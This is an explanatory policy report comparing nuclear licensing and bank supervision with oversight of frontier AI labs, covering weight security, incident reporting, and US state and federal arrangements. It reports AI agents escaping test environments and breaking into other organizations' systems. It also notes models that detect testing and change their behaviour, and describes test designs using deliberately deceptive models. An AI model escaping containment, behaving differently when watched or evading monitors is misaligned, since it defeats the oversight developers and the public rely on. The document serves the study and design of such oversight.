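# Applying nuclear-safety and bank-security practices to frontier AI developers

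## What is protected at an AI lab and how nuclear plants and banks are overseen

A frontier AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains models that are among the most capable of their day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These companies own things that criminals and foreign governments want to steal, and they run systems that could do widespread harm if something went wrong. Nuclear plants and banks faced versions of both problems long before AI companies did. Over decades, governments and firms in those industries developed licensing, resident inspectors, bank examiners, peer review, security standards and insurance pools. Many researchers and some officials now propose applying these practices to AI.

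### Assets and attackers

A lab's most valuable asset is the file containing its model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The finished weights hold most of the value of an expensive training run. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers without the developer seeing, and can retrain it so that it no longer refuses requests. The developer still has the original, so it may not notice the theft, and no one can recover the stolen copy. Labs also cannot keep the file offline, because they have to load it onto many machines to serve their customers.

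The training code and the research ideas behind it would help a rival build a comparable model for less money. Training data need protection because someone who tampers with them may be able to plant a behavior that shows up only when a particular phrase appears. An intruder could use the research computers to reach everything else, and their computing power is itself worth stealing.

Outside thieves range from lone hackers to intelligence services. Insiders are employees and contractors who may misuse their access for money, out of conviction or under threat. Saboteurs want to corrupt or destroy a model and may not want a copy of it. Labs also have to guard against their own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by acting on computers and sometimes do things without permission. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments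 and entered other organizations' systems, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents, including the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Such an agent resembles an insider because it starts with working credentials and a place inside the security perimeter.

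In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit US research organization, set out the usual scale for how well a lab protects its weights. Each security level (SL) corresponds to the strongest class of attack that a lab at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attack that the lab could probably stop | Rough resources behind the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
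| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professional hackers | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

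The assumed attacker's budget is a thousand times larger at SL5 than at SL3. The scale measures only resistance to the theft of weights, so a lab could reach SL5 and still train a model that behaves dangerously.

### Safety, security and the two source industries

Safety means preventing accidents, and security means stopping adversaries. Engineers can learn a lot about the risk of a pump failing from how often pumps have failed before. Past attacks are a weaker guide to future ones, because an attacker chooses when to strike, looks for the weakest barrier and changes plans when defenders improve. An AI agent's misbehavior is an accident in that its developer never intended it, but the agent may also search for a way around each barrier, as an intruder would.

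Nuclear plants and banks have to handle both failures and deliberate attacks. A plant has emergency cooling in case a pipe breaks and armed guards in case someone attacks. A bank holds capital against bad loans and defends its accounts against fraud and hackers.

No company may operate a commercial nuclear reactor in the US without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which also inspects civilian plants. Federal law kept reactors in government hands until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies own them under license from the Atomic Energy Commission. That agency was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. Critics argued that no agency could properly do both jobs, and Congress split it up in 1974. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975. It stations resident inspectors at operating plants, and it expanded that program after a reactor at Three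 Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it ordered plants to prepare for stronger assaults.

Bank supervision has a longer and messier history. Congress created the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency in 1863 to charter national banks and examine their soundness. A panic in 1907 led to the creation of the Federal Reserve in 1913, and thousands of bank failures in the early 1930s led to the creation of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in 1933. All three agencies still supervise banks, alongside state regulators. Depositors cannot tell from outside whether a bank's loans are good, and when they lose faith in one bank, they tend to pull their money out of others. Deposit insurance calms these runs but moves part of the loss to the insurer, which gives the government a reason to inspect banks before they fail. Examiners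 review a bank's books, controls and risk decisions, and they do so year-round at the largest banks.

### What RAND found in existing compliance regimes

A compliance regime is a set of security requirements together with the body that sets them, checks compliance and punishes breaches. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examines American regimes to see what one for AI might need. It refers to seven cases in its text but lists eight in its overview: nuclear regulation, the payment card industry's data security standard (PCI DSS), and the rules for high-risk chemical plants, the electric grid, health records, classified information held by contractors, defense contractors' networks, and cloud services sold to federal agencies. The team deliberately chose a mix of compulsory and voluntary regimes, most run by government but PCI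 DSS run by industry. The study's financial case is card security rather than bank supervision, so it is only indirectly relevant to bank examiners.

The team also held 17 interviews from January through March 2025 with people in the federal government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. It used the SL scale as a reference point and asked which controls labs find hardest to put in place and where government could help. Relatively few interviewees were working at AI labs at the time, and a change of presidential administration made some federal experts reluctant to take part.

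The regimes began for different reasons. Nuclear and chemical rules exist because a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company, so the company has too little reason to pay for preventing it. Card companies created PCI DSS without waiting for government because one careless merchant could expose data that belonged to the whole system. Other regimes protect patients' records or the government's own secrets. AI labs arguably have all of these problems.

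Across the cases Mitch and colleagues identify four elements that a working regime needs.

Effective oversight first requires a body with legal authority, expertise and enough staff. For years the electricity industry's own organization ran voluntary reliability standards that some utilities did not fully follow. It asked Congress for the power to penalize them and got it in 2005. Legal authority is also of limited use without enough staff. The federal office that enforces health-privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose sharply.

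The regime also needs requirements that are clear enough for an assessor to check a company against them. Shared requirements also help in a competitive industry, because a company loses less by spending on security if it trusts its rivals to meet the same standard.

Overseers use company reports, inspections and outside assessments to check whether companies comply. The NRC requires plants to report performance indicators and security events, then focuses its inspections on plants with repeated or serious events. The Defense Department at first let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of contractors and found some that lacked multifactor authentication and protected sensitive information poorly. The department later required many contractors to bring in outside assessors.

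Enforcement gives a company a reason to act on the findings. The NRC can modify, suspend or revoke a license, and it publishes its violation notices. In most of the cases, though, overseers seldom punish. They usually ask for a correction plan with deadlines and reserve penalties for serious, repeated or willful violations.

The RAND team acknowledges that the evidence for this list is limited. There is too little public data on how secure the regulated companies are to say which regime gives the best protection. The case histories are good evidence that a regime can fail when one element is weak, but much weaker evidence that a regime with all four elements will keep out a determined state.

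### Three ways to write a requirement

A prescriptive requirement specifies the measure a company must take. PCI DSS is mostly prescriptive. Its 12 requirements set out how merchants, processors and banks must control access to their networks, map where card data travel and test their defenses. Detailed rules suit the card business because its members handle the same kind of data on broadly similar systems. A company that cannot follow a rule as written may use another method if it shows that the method meets the same objective.

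An outcome-based requirement names the result and leaves the method to the company. The NRC's rule on attacks is a nuclear example. The agency describes the attacker that a plant must be able to defeat, known as the design basis threat. The plant's operator then draws up a plan of barriers, guards and procedures, which the NRC reviews and tests with mock assaults. (The agency's security rules contain plenty of prescriptive detail as well.)

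A risk-informed requirement is stricter where the risk is greater. Since 2004, an NRC rule has allowed plant operators to sort equipment by how much each item contributes to the risk of a serious accident. Operators estimate this partly with probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure probabilities of parts and barriers to calculate the likelihood of an accident. Items that contribute little can then be exempted from some of the special treatment that reactor equipment normally gets.

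The choice between prescriptive and flexible rules affects how much an overseer has to know. An assessor can check a prescriptive rule quickly, and one security manager told the RAND team that such rules were easier to follow because they were clear. A common complaint about prescriptive rules is that companies meet the listed requirements and stop thinking about security. Requiring a fence also makes little sense for a university building that stores dangerous chemicals in the middle of an open campus, where controlling the doors would work better. Flexible rules avoid this, but someone then has to judge whether each company's plan is good enough, and competent reviewers may disagree.

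This difficulty is greater for AI because security standards for labs are still being developed. But there are few labs, so an overseer could examine each one closely. Mitch and colleagues propose that a government-run AI regime combine all three types of requirement. They also outline an industry-run certification, an approval scheme for AI sold to federal agencies, and a looser option in which companies regulate themselves with government help.

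### What binds labs today

Congress has not passed a law that sets safety or security standards for frontier models, although members have proposed several bills. The states moved first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state.

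New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It mandates frameworks and transparency reports identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) explains. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York placed its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. That office has opened registration for developers, and in November the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Illinois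 has a similar law that starts in 2027.

New York's definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. California's definition counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so secret copying by a foreign intelligence service might never qualify.

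Neither state requires a minimum security level such as SL3. Each developer writes its own framework and is accountable to the state for following it. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The approach builds on what companies were already doing. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, counted twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025 covering evaluations for severe risks, information security and safeguards on release.

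The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter must state which attackers its defenses are meant to stop, including insiders and outside attackers not working for a state. This requirement is outcome-based, but the company has a large say in what the outcome should be. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that US companies have signed the code. Meta declined to sign when the code first appeared.

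The US executive branch has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 created a framework that lets companies give the government access to new models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Officials completed the details in August but kept them private. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public does not know which models the framework covers or which "trusted partners" get early access. The government can also compel companies to act. In June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access, a step that the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls unprecedented.

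The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is owned by SpaceX. Mascellino describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems found. Large banks divide this work similarly among business units, internal audit, outside auditors and the board. The controls Mascellino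 lists cover the conduct of models but not the protection of weights from theft.

On December 3, the six companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will aim to have held a board committee meeting on its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for completing any work. The pledges remain voluntary. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

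The Accord contains a plan for verification but little else from RAND's four elements. The companies write the standards and hire the people who check them, and no public body can penalize a company that falls short. New York will have an office, fines and a deadline for reports, but its law leaves most of the substance to each developer's framework. An NRC licensee or a national bank answers to an agency that writes binding rules, sends its own staff inside and can shut the business down.

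People disagree about how much of that difference AI policy should close, and four views recur. Some want a government regulator like the ones for nuclear plants, with licenses, binding standards and on-site inspectors. Others want to follow bank supervision by placing examiners or embedded evaluators inside the companies, where they could question decisions as managers make them. A third group would rather have the industry run its own certification and peer review, enforced through contracts and insurers. Skeptics think that reactors and banks are poor analogies for AI, and that practices copied from them could slow useful work or create unwarranted confidence.

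## The case for a government regulator on the nuclear model

Nuclear rules address the risk that a catastrophe could mostly hurt people outside the company. Supporters of a nuclear-style regulator for AI think a stolen or misbehaving model poses the same risk, so they would require developers to prove to a public agency that a system is safe before it runs.

Most products face a looser rule, under which a company can sell them until somebody shows that they are dangerous, and people who get hurt can sue. Lawsuits are a poor deterrent to catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose an accident would cause $500 billion in damage and the company responsible is worth $50 billion. Even if the company loses everything in court, others bear nine-tenths of the loss, and the company has no financial reason to prevent that part.

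The company also knows far more about its system than anyone else does. If the government has to prove danger, it must do so with less information, and the system keeps running in the meantime. Requiring the company to prove safety gives it a reason to do the research, because missing evidence counts against it. A license that every lab needs would also take away the advantage of skimping on safety, at least among companies in the same country.

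The strength of this argument depends on how bad an AI failure could be. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens because the worst case in each could kill thousands of people within months. For reactors, Ortega cites a 1975 NRC report whose upper bound was 3,000 deaths soon after an accident and 60,000 later deaths from cancer. For AI, the evidence is expert warnings about bioweapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control. Ortega accepts that the systems in public use in March 2025 did not seem to pose such threats.

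Mitch and colleagues likewise found little precedent for a private company's AI security lapse causing great harm to society. They concluded that the choice of regime may depend on how policymakers perceive the risk. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 showed that labs can lose control of their systems, but they did not cause deaths on anything like this scale. Supporters of licensing reply that its purpose is to act before such deaths occur.

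### How the NRC licenses and watches a reactor

A company that wants to run a reactor applies to the NRC for a license. It can apply for a construction permit first and an operating license later, or for both together. The application includes a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and contains calculations of how the reactor and its safety equipment would respond to accidents such as a burst cooling pipe. NRC engineers question the company in writing, check important calculations and publish their evaluation. A standing committee of outside experts gives the commission a separate opinion, and people who live nearby can challenge the application at a hearing.

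The applicant bears the burden of proof throughout, so a company whose evidence is inconclusive does not get a license. To grant one, the NRC must find "reasonable assurance" that the plant will adequately protect the public, a demanding standard that falls short of a guarantee.

The license comes with technical specifications, which set limits on conditions such as temperature and pressure and list the equipment that must be working. If a required pump breaks and the crew cannot fix it within the allowed time, they must shut the reactor down without waiting for an inspector's order. The company can make minor changes to the plant on its own, but it needs the NRC's approval for any change that would increase the chance of an accident by more than a minimal amount. An AI regulator would need a similar rule for which model updates require a new review, because developers update their models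 often.

The license also depends on the plant's security plan for defeating the design basis threat. Once the NRC has approved that plan, the operator cannot weaken it without permission.

Most operating sites have two resident inspectors, who have offices at the plant and can go almost anywhere in it without warning. They watch the control room, read maintenance records and attend meetings. The agency moves them to another site after several years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. Specialists from regional offices visit to examine subjects such as fire protection or computer security in more depth.

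Operators must also report their own problems. They must notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of many less serious events, such as an unplanned shutdown. For many of these events, they have 60 days to send a written report on the cause and the repair. The NRC publishes most of these reports, so when one plant finds a fault, other operators can check their own plants for it.

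The NRC gives each inspection finding a color based on how much it matters for safety. Green means very low significance, and white, yellow and red indicate increasing significance. The NRC follows a published scheme for sending more inspectors and involving more senior officials as a plant collects more serious findings. Managers therefore know roughly what a bad result will bring, and inspectors who find a small fault don't have to choose between ignoring it and threatening to close the plant.

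The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant even if there has been no accident. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The NRC acted because it no longer trusted the way the company ran the plant, and the company had to win back that trust before restarting.

President Trump ordered a broad rewrite of the NRC's rules in May 2025, partly to speed up licensing, so some of these details may change.

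### Proving that a model is safe

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes the closest AI counterpart to the license application. A regulator would name the main categories of risk from advanced AI and set an acceptable limit for each. A developer would have to present evidence that its activities keep every risk below its limit. The paper's sample limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for AI systems escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock from sudden automation.

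Wasil and colleagues offer these numbers only as illustrations. They also give no time period, whereas the nuclear goal they cite is that core damage should be expected less than once in 10,000 years. For a company that releases ten models a year, a 1 in 100,000 chance per model would be a very different requirement from the same chance per year.

The evidence could come from several sources, including how a model behaves when people test it. In a "sandwiching" experiment, for example, a novice gives the feedback that trains a model on some task, and an expert then checks whether the model has learned to give answers that merely seem right to the novice. This simulates a future in which models know more than the people who supervise them.

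Cognitive evidence concerns what happens inside the model. To test a developer's tools for gathering it, Wasil and colleagues suggest that researchers train one model to follow instructions and another to ignore them whenever it infers that no one is watching. The researchers then choose inputs on which both models behave identically, and the developer has to tell the models apart using only their internal workings. A harder version uses 100 models, of which an unknown number are deceptive.

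Developers could also offer evidence about how they trained the model, including mathematical proofs that a system will stay within certain bounds. Finally, they could show that the company itself has good information security, a strong safety culture and the capacity to respond to emergencies.

In 2024 much of this evidence did not exist. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that research on the inner workings of models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that there were few formal guarantees for frontier systems. Behavioral tests were much further along, but David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned in fall 2026, warned that models are getting better at noticing when someone is testing them and may behave differently afterward, as Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports.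 An inspector's presence does not change how a reactor behaves, although it might change how its operators do.

A strict version of affirmative safety could therefore block the release of the most capable models until the science improves. Some supporters would welcome that. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Seals on the shuttle's boosters had eroded on earlier flights without disaster, and Feynman argued that this didn't guarantee the next flight would be safe, because nobody fully understood the erosion. By the same reasoning, a developer hasn't shown that its model is safe just because the model has caused no catastrophe so far. A regulator that accepted weaker evidence would let more models through, but it would be relying on the kind of track record that Feynman distrusted.

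In *When code isn't law* (2024), Brian Judge, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell point out that when expert agencies in aviation and nuclear power check a design against rules, they assume that engineers specified the design. The behavior of a modern AI model emerges from training, so an inspector cannot determine it from a design. They would still have an expert agency, which would license developers, require them to disclose their training data and methods, and be able to intervene quickly when something goes wrong. Meanwhile, governments would support research on kinds of AI that are easier to license because people can formally verify their behavior.

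### RAND's SAFE-AI plan

Mitch and colleagues give the fullest picture of what a government regime for AI security might look like. Their illustrative plan, SAFE-AI, is meant to prevent the theft, misuse and compromise of high-risk general-purpose models. Congress would turn the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation into a regulator. A board would oversee major decisions, and its five members would be appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, like the five commissioners who run the NRC.

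The plan sorts labs by how much computation they use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). In the example thresholds, a lab that uses more than 10²⁶ operations is in the top tier. It must write a security plan aimed at stopping attacks by states and undergo regular audits and government-run penetration tests. A lab that uses between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations must write a plan to meet baseline standards and undergo an annual audit. A lab that uses fewer than 10²³ must register its models and certify its own compliance.

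Computing power is easy to measure before a model exists, so it is a practical way to decide who needs attention, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A developer that finds a more efficient training method could build a dangerous model in a lower tier, and the board would have to notice and move the threshold. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, instead has a hazard scale that follows the Energy Department's categories for its nuclear facilities, which depend on whether an accident could do serious harm beyond the site, elsewhere on the site or only close to the source. Grading by consequences is closer to what the public cares about, but somebody has to estimate those consequences first, which is much harder for a new model than counting operations.

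SAFE-AI's baseline rules correspond roughly to SL3 on RAND's scale, and its tougher outcome standards correspond to SL3 and SL4. A fully compliant lab could therefore still be vulnerable to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which only SL5 covers. Like RAND's scale, the plan focuses on security and mostly does not address how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it.

Government staff would inspect labs remotely and in person. They would interview executives and security staff, walk through the process of training a model, and compare what they saw with the lab's written plan. Labs would report significant security incidents within 72 hours and submit a quarterly summary of lesser ones. Employees could report violations confidentially, with protection against retaliation. Specialists from the National Security Agency or the government's civilian cybersecurity agency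 could attack a lab's systems to test its defenses.

A lab that failed an audit would first receive a list of problems and a deadline for fixing them, such as 30 days for a critical failure or 90 for a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, it would be fined. Example penalties run from $100,000 for late or incomplete paperwork to $10 million or more for systemic failures, plus perhaps $5 million for each day the problem continues. Total fines might be capped at 2 percent of annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the cap would be $1 billion, and the daily fines would take more than six months to reach it. A company racing to release a valuable model might decide to pay the fines instead of fixing the problem.

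The most powerful sanction in the plan is probably the regulator's authority to halt the training or release of a model until the lab fixes critical problems, because money alone would not make up for months of lost time against competitors. Mitch and colleagues expect SAFE-AI, a hypothetical regime, to achieve the best security and the highest compliance of the four approaches they compare, but also to place the heaviest burden on industry.

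### Reporting incidents and preparing for emergencies

Ortega's proposal focuses on what happens after release. Before putting a frontier system into public use, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. The company would break that broad claim into narrower ones and give evidence for each. One might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert find and exploit software flaws.

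An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case. If a user with no security background did manage to find and exploit a flaw with the model's help, the company would have to report it even if nobody was harmed. This definition is useful because nobody can list in advance every way a general-purpose model might go wrong. It also covers near misses, which are more common than disasters and can provide the same lessons. The drawback is that the company writes the claims, and a vague case would give it less to report. An agency would therefore need some way to reject poorly written cases.

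Ortega would require companies to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, compared with 72 hours under SAFE-AI. The agency could coordinate an emergency response and examine the system involved, including some of its internals. It could then require changes at every relevant company, even those that had no incident. The NRC did much the same in 2012 after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, when it ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power.

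Ortega limits the regime to publicly released systems, but notes that companies could in principle write such cases for internal use too. This limit looks too narrow, because the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models began in test environments. A nuclear license covers a reactor from the moment it first runs, whether or not it sells electricity. An equivalent AI license would have to cover testing and use inside the lab.

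Reporting an incident helps less if nobody has agreed what to do next. An American nuclear operator must have an emergency plan before it can get a license. The plan specifies who raises the alarm and who tells residents to take shelter or leave, and the plant rehearses it with state and local authorities every two years. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI has nothing comparable. Labs' published policies contain triggers for their own decisions, such as withholding a model that passes a danger threshold without adequate safeguards, but much less about how labs, cloud providers, power companies and governments would act together.

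Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and each organization would file its response plans in a standard form. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organization would do and what resources it had set aside. Officials could then look for gaps between plans. For example, a lab might expect its cloud provider to cut off a runaway model when the provider has no plan to do so. Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation or access to public computing power. Companies might also post bonds that they would lose if a trigger occurred and they failed to act.

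Part of the case for a government regulator comes from experiments in which players pay into a shared fund to avoid a disaster. When players do not know how much money is needed to prevent it, cooperation tends to collapse, even among people who would prefer to cooperate, because each player doubts that the others will pay. Mengesha thinks that labs face a similar problem and that seeing one another's plans would help, possibly even if the plans were not legally binding.

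Mengesha acknowledges that the comparison with nuclear power has limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so countries don't need to argue about terms during a crisis. AI incidents are harder to classify. A model might copy itself out of a lab and then fail to improve itself, leaving people unsure how much danger they are in. If the company had posted a bond, someone would have to decide whether the event triggered it. Nuclear regulators also developed their procedures over decades and after serious accidents, and AI regulators may not have that much time.

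### What the proposals take from nuclear regulation

| Proposal | Nuclear steps it copies | Nuclear steps it omits or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative safety (Wasil and colleagues) | Burden of proof on the developer; limits set by a regulator | Resident inspectors; graded findings |
| Expert agency (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell) | Licensing; required disclosures; power to intervene quickly | Resident inspectors; graded findings |
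| SAFE-AI (Mitch and colleagues) | Approved security plan; inspections; incident reports; graduated penalties; power to halt work | Operating license; resident inspectors |
| Incident regime (Ortega) | Written safety argument before release; rapid reports; investigations; mandatory fixes | Operating license; resident inspectors; graded findings |
| Scenario Response Registry (Mengesha) | Emergency plans filed in advance; drills | Operating license; burden of proof; inspectors; power to shut down |

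None of the five includes resident inspectors, which is surprising because the NRC staffs more than 50 plant sites and there are far fewer frontier labs. A lab also changes its models and procedures much faster than a plant changes its equipment, so the findings of an annual inspection can quickly go out of date. But an inspector at a lab would have little to enforce until somebody wrote an equivalent of the detailed license conditions that reactor inspectors check.

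### Bills and public calls in 2026

Congress is considering how much of the nuclear model to adopt. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act with Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act is closer to nuclear licensing because it would also require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the company would have to wait if officials had doubts.

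The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Officials could still block a model, but without standards to cite, they would have to show that it was too dangerous, which would return much of the burden of proof to the government. Even the MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies at release, when a lab may already have been running the model internally for months. A third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, comes closest to resident inspectors because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but none of the three is law.

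According to *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026), leading figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were calling for external governance by mid-September 2026, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the safety worries as "made up". Two weeks later, all four companies signed the voluntary White House Accord.

Robinson resigned within days. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's advanced model launches and led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", a line quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He argued that trial and error no longer works for such capable systems, and that labs should copy nuclear plants and aviation, with several layers of safeguards and slow,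 careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

Chen's Engadget article, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (2026), presented Robinson's advice as a call for regulation, but his main point seems to have been about how labs operate. According to a Chinese-language account, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he wanted to discuss something deeper than particular rules or new laws. That account locates the problem in company culture. A lab could adopt much of his advice without any new law.

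In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 24 Live Science opinion article, Bhardwaj also draws on nuclear power without asking for a new NRC. Bhardwaj calls government regulation essential but thinks companies can act sooner by regulating themselves, as the nuclear industry did.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI responded to Robinson by saying it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. That same week, it shelved the launch of a new model that had failed its safety tests. A company can evidently hold a product back without a regulator. But OpenAI wrote and graded the tests itself, and it could have chosen to launch the model anyway. Under a nuclear-style license, a regulator would decide whether to allow the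 launch.

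## The case for bank-style supervision from inside the company

A license can determine whether a lab may release a model, but a lab takes many of its risks before release. In an ordinary month, its managers might change how they reward a model during training, or let an internal AI agent run commands on more of the company's computers. Rules written a year earlier may not cover either decision. Supporters of bank-style supervision therefore want skilled outsiders inside the company all year, with access to confidential information and the freedom to judge what looks dangerous.

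Banks pose a similar problem. A trader can change a bank's risks in minutes, and a new financial product can satisfy every written rule and still be dangerous. Supervisors enforce some fixed rules, such as minimum capital levels, but spend much of their time asking whether managers understand the risks they are taking. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), slow-changing industries such as nuclear power are probably the wrong place to look for ways to manage AI risk. Finance is a better place because its risks also change quickly.

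The second argument for supervision from inside the company is confidentiality. A lab that publishes a safety report has to consider rivals and lawsuits. It can be franker with a supervisor who must keep its secrets, and can share failed tests, training methods and the internal debate over whether to launch.

Outsiders have mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. A badly behaved model could also do damage while only employees are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Whether anyone notices depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether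 its monitors cover every place where the model runs, and an outsider who receives only the finished model can't check those procedures.

### How examiners supervise a large bank

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) assigns a year-round team of examiners to each of the largest national banks, traditionally with offices in the bank's buildings. An examiner-in-charge plans the year's work, and some team members follow a single subject, such as trading or computer security. They read the reports that go to senior managers and meet the bank's risk staff regularly.

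The team also examines particular activities in depth. In a review of business lending, examiners pull a sample of loan files, judge whether each borrower can repay, and compare their grades with the bank's. If the bank's grades are consistently too generous, it is probably setting aside too little money for losses. (Supervisors also use stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a severe recession.)

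Federal law lets examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. A bank can show examiners its lawyers' advice without giving up the right to withhold it from people who sue the bank. In return, examiners keep what they learn secret. The bank also may not publish its rating or the examiners' letters without permission. This secrecy makes managers more willing to talk and stops a bad report from starting a run on the bank.

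Examiners rate a bank from 1 (the best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They then use their judgment to give it an overall rating, rather than averaging the six scores, so poor management can lower a profitable bank's rating. A bad rating raises what the bank pays for deposit insurance and can keep it from buying other banks.

When examiners find a weakness, they usually first issue a written demand called a "matter requiring attention". It describes the problem, its cause, the likely consequences and the fix they expect. The bank commits to a deadline, and examiners check the fix before they close the matter. If the bank delays, the agency can move to a private agreement and then to a public order that it can enforce in court. It can also ban individuals from banking and impose fines, which can exceed $2 million a day for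 the worst violations. Ultimately, the government can close the bank.

Supervisors can also limit a bank's growth without closing it. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and controls. The cap lasted more than seven years. A similar order for AI might let a lab keep serving its customers but bar it from training a more capable model until it fixed its monitoring.

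Bankers have long complained that examiners write up trivial paperwork faults, and after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, others said that examiners were too slow to act on serious ones. In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed to reserve matters requiring attention mainly for problems that could materially harm a bank's finances. The Federal Reserve gave its examiners similar instructions that fall. AI policymakers would therefore be copying a system whose agencies are limiting examiners' use of judgment, the feature that makes it attractive.

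### Three lines of defense and the checking of models

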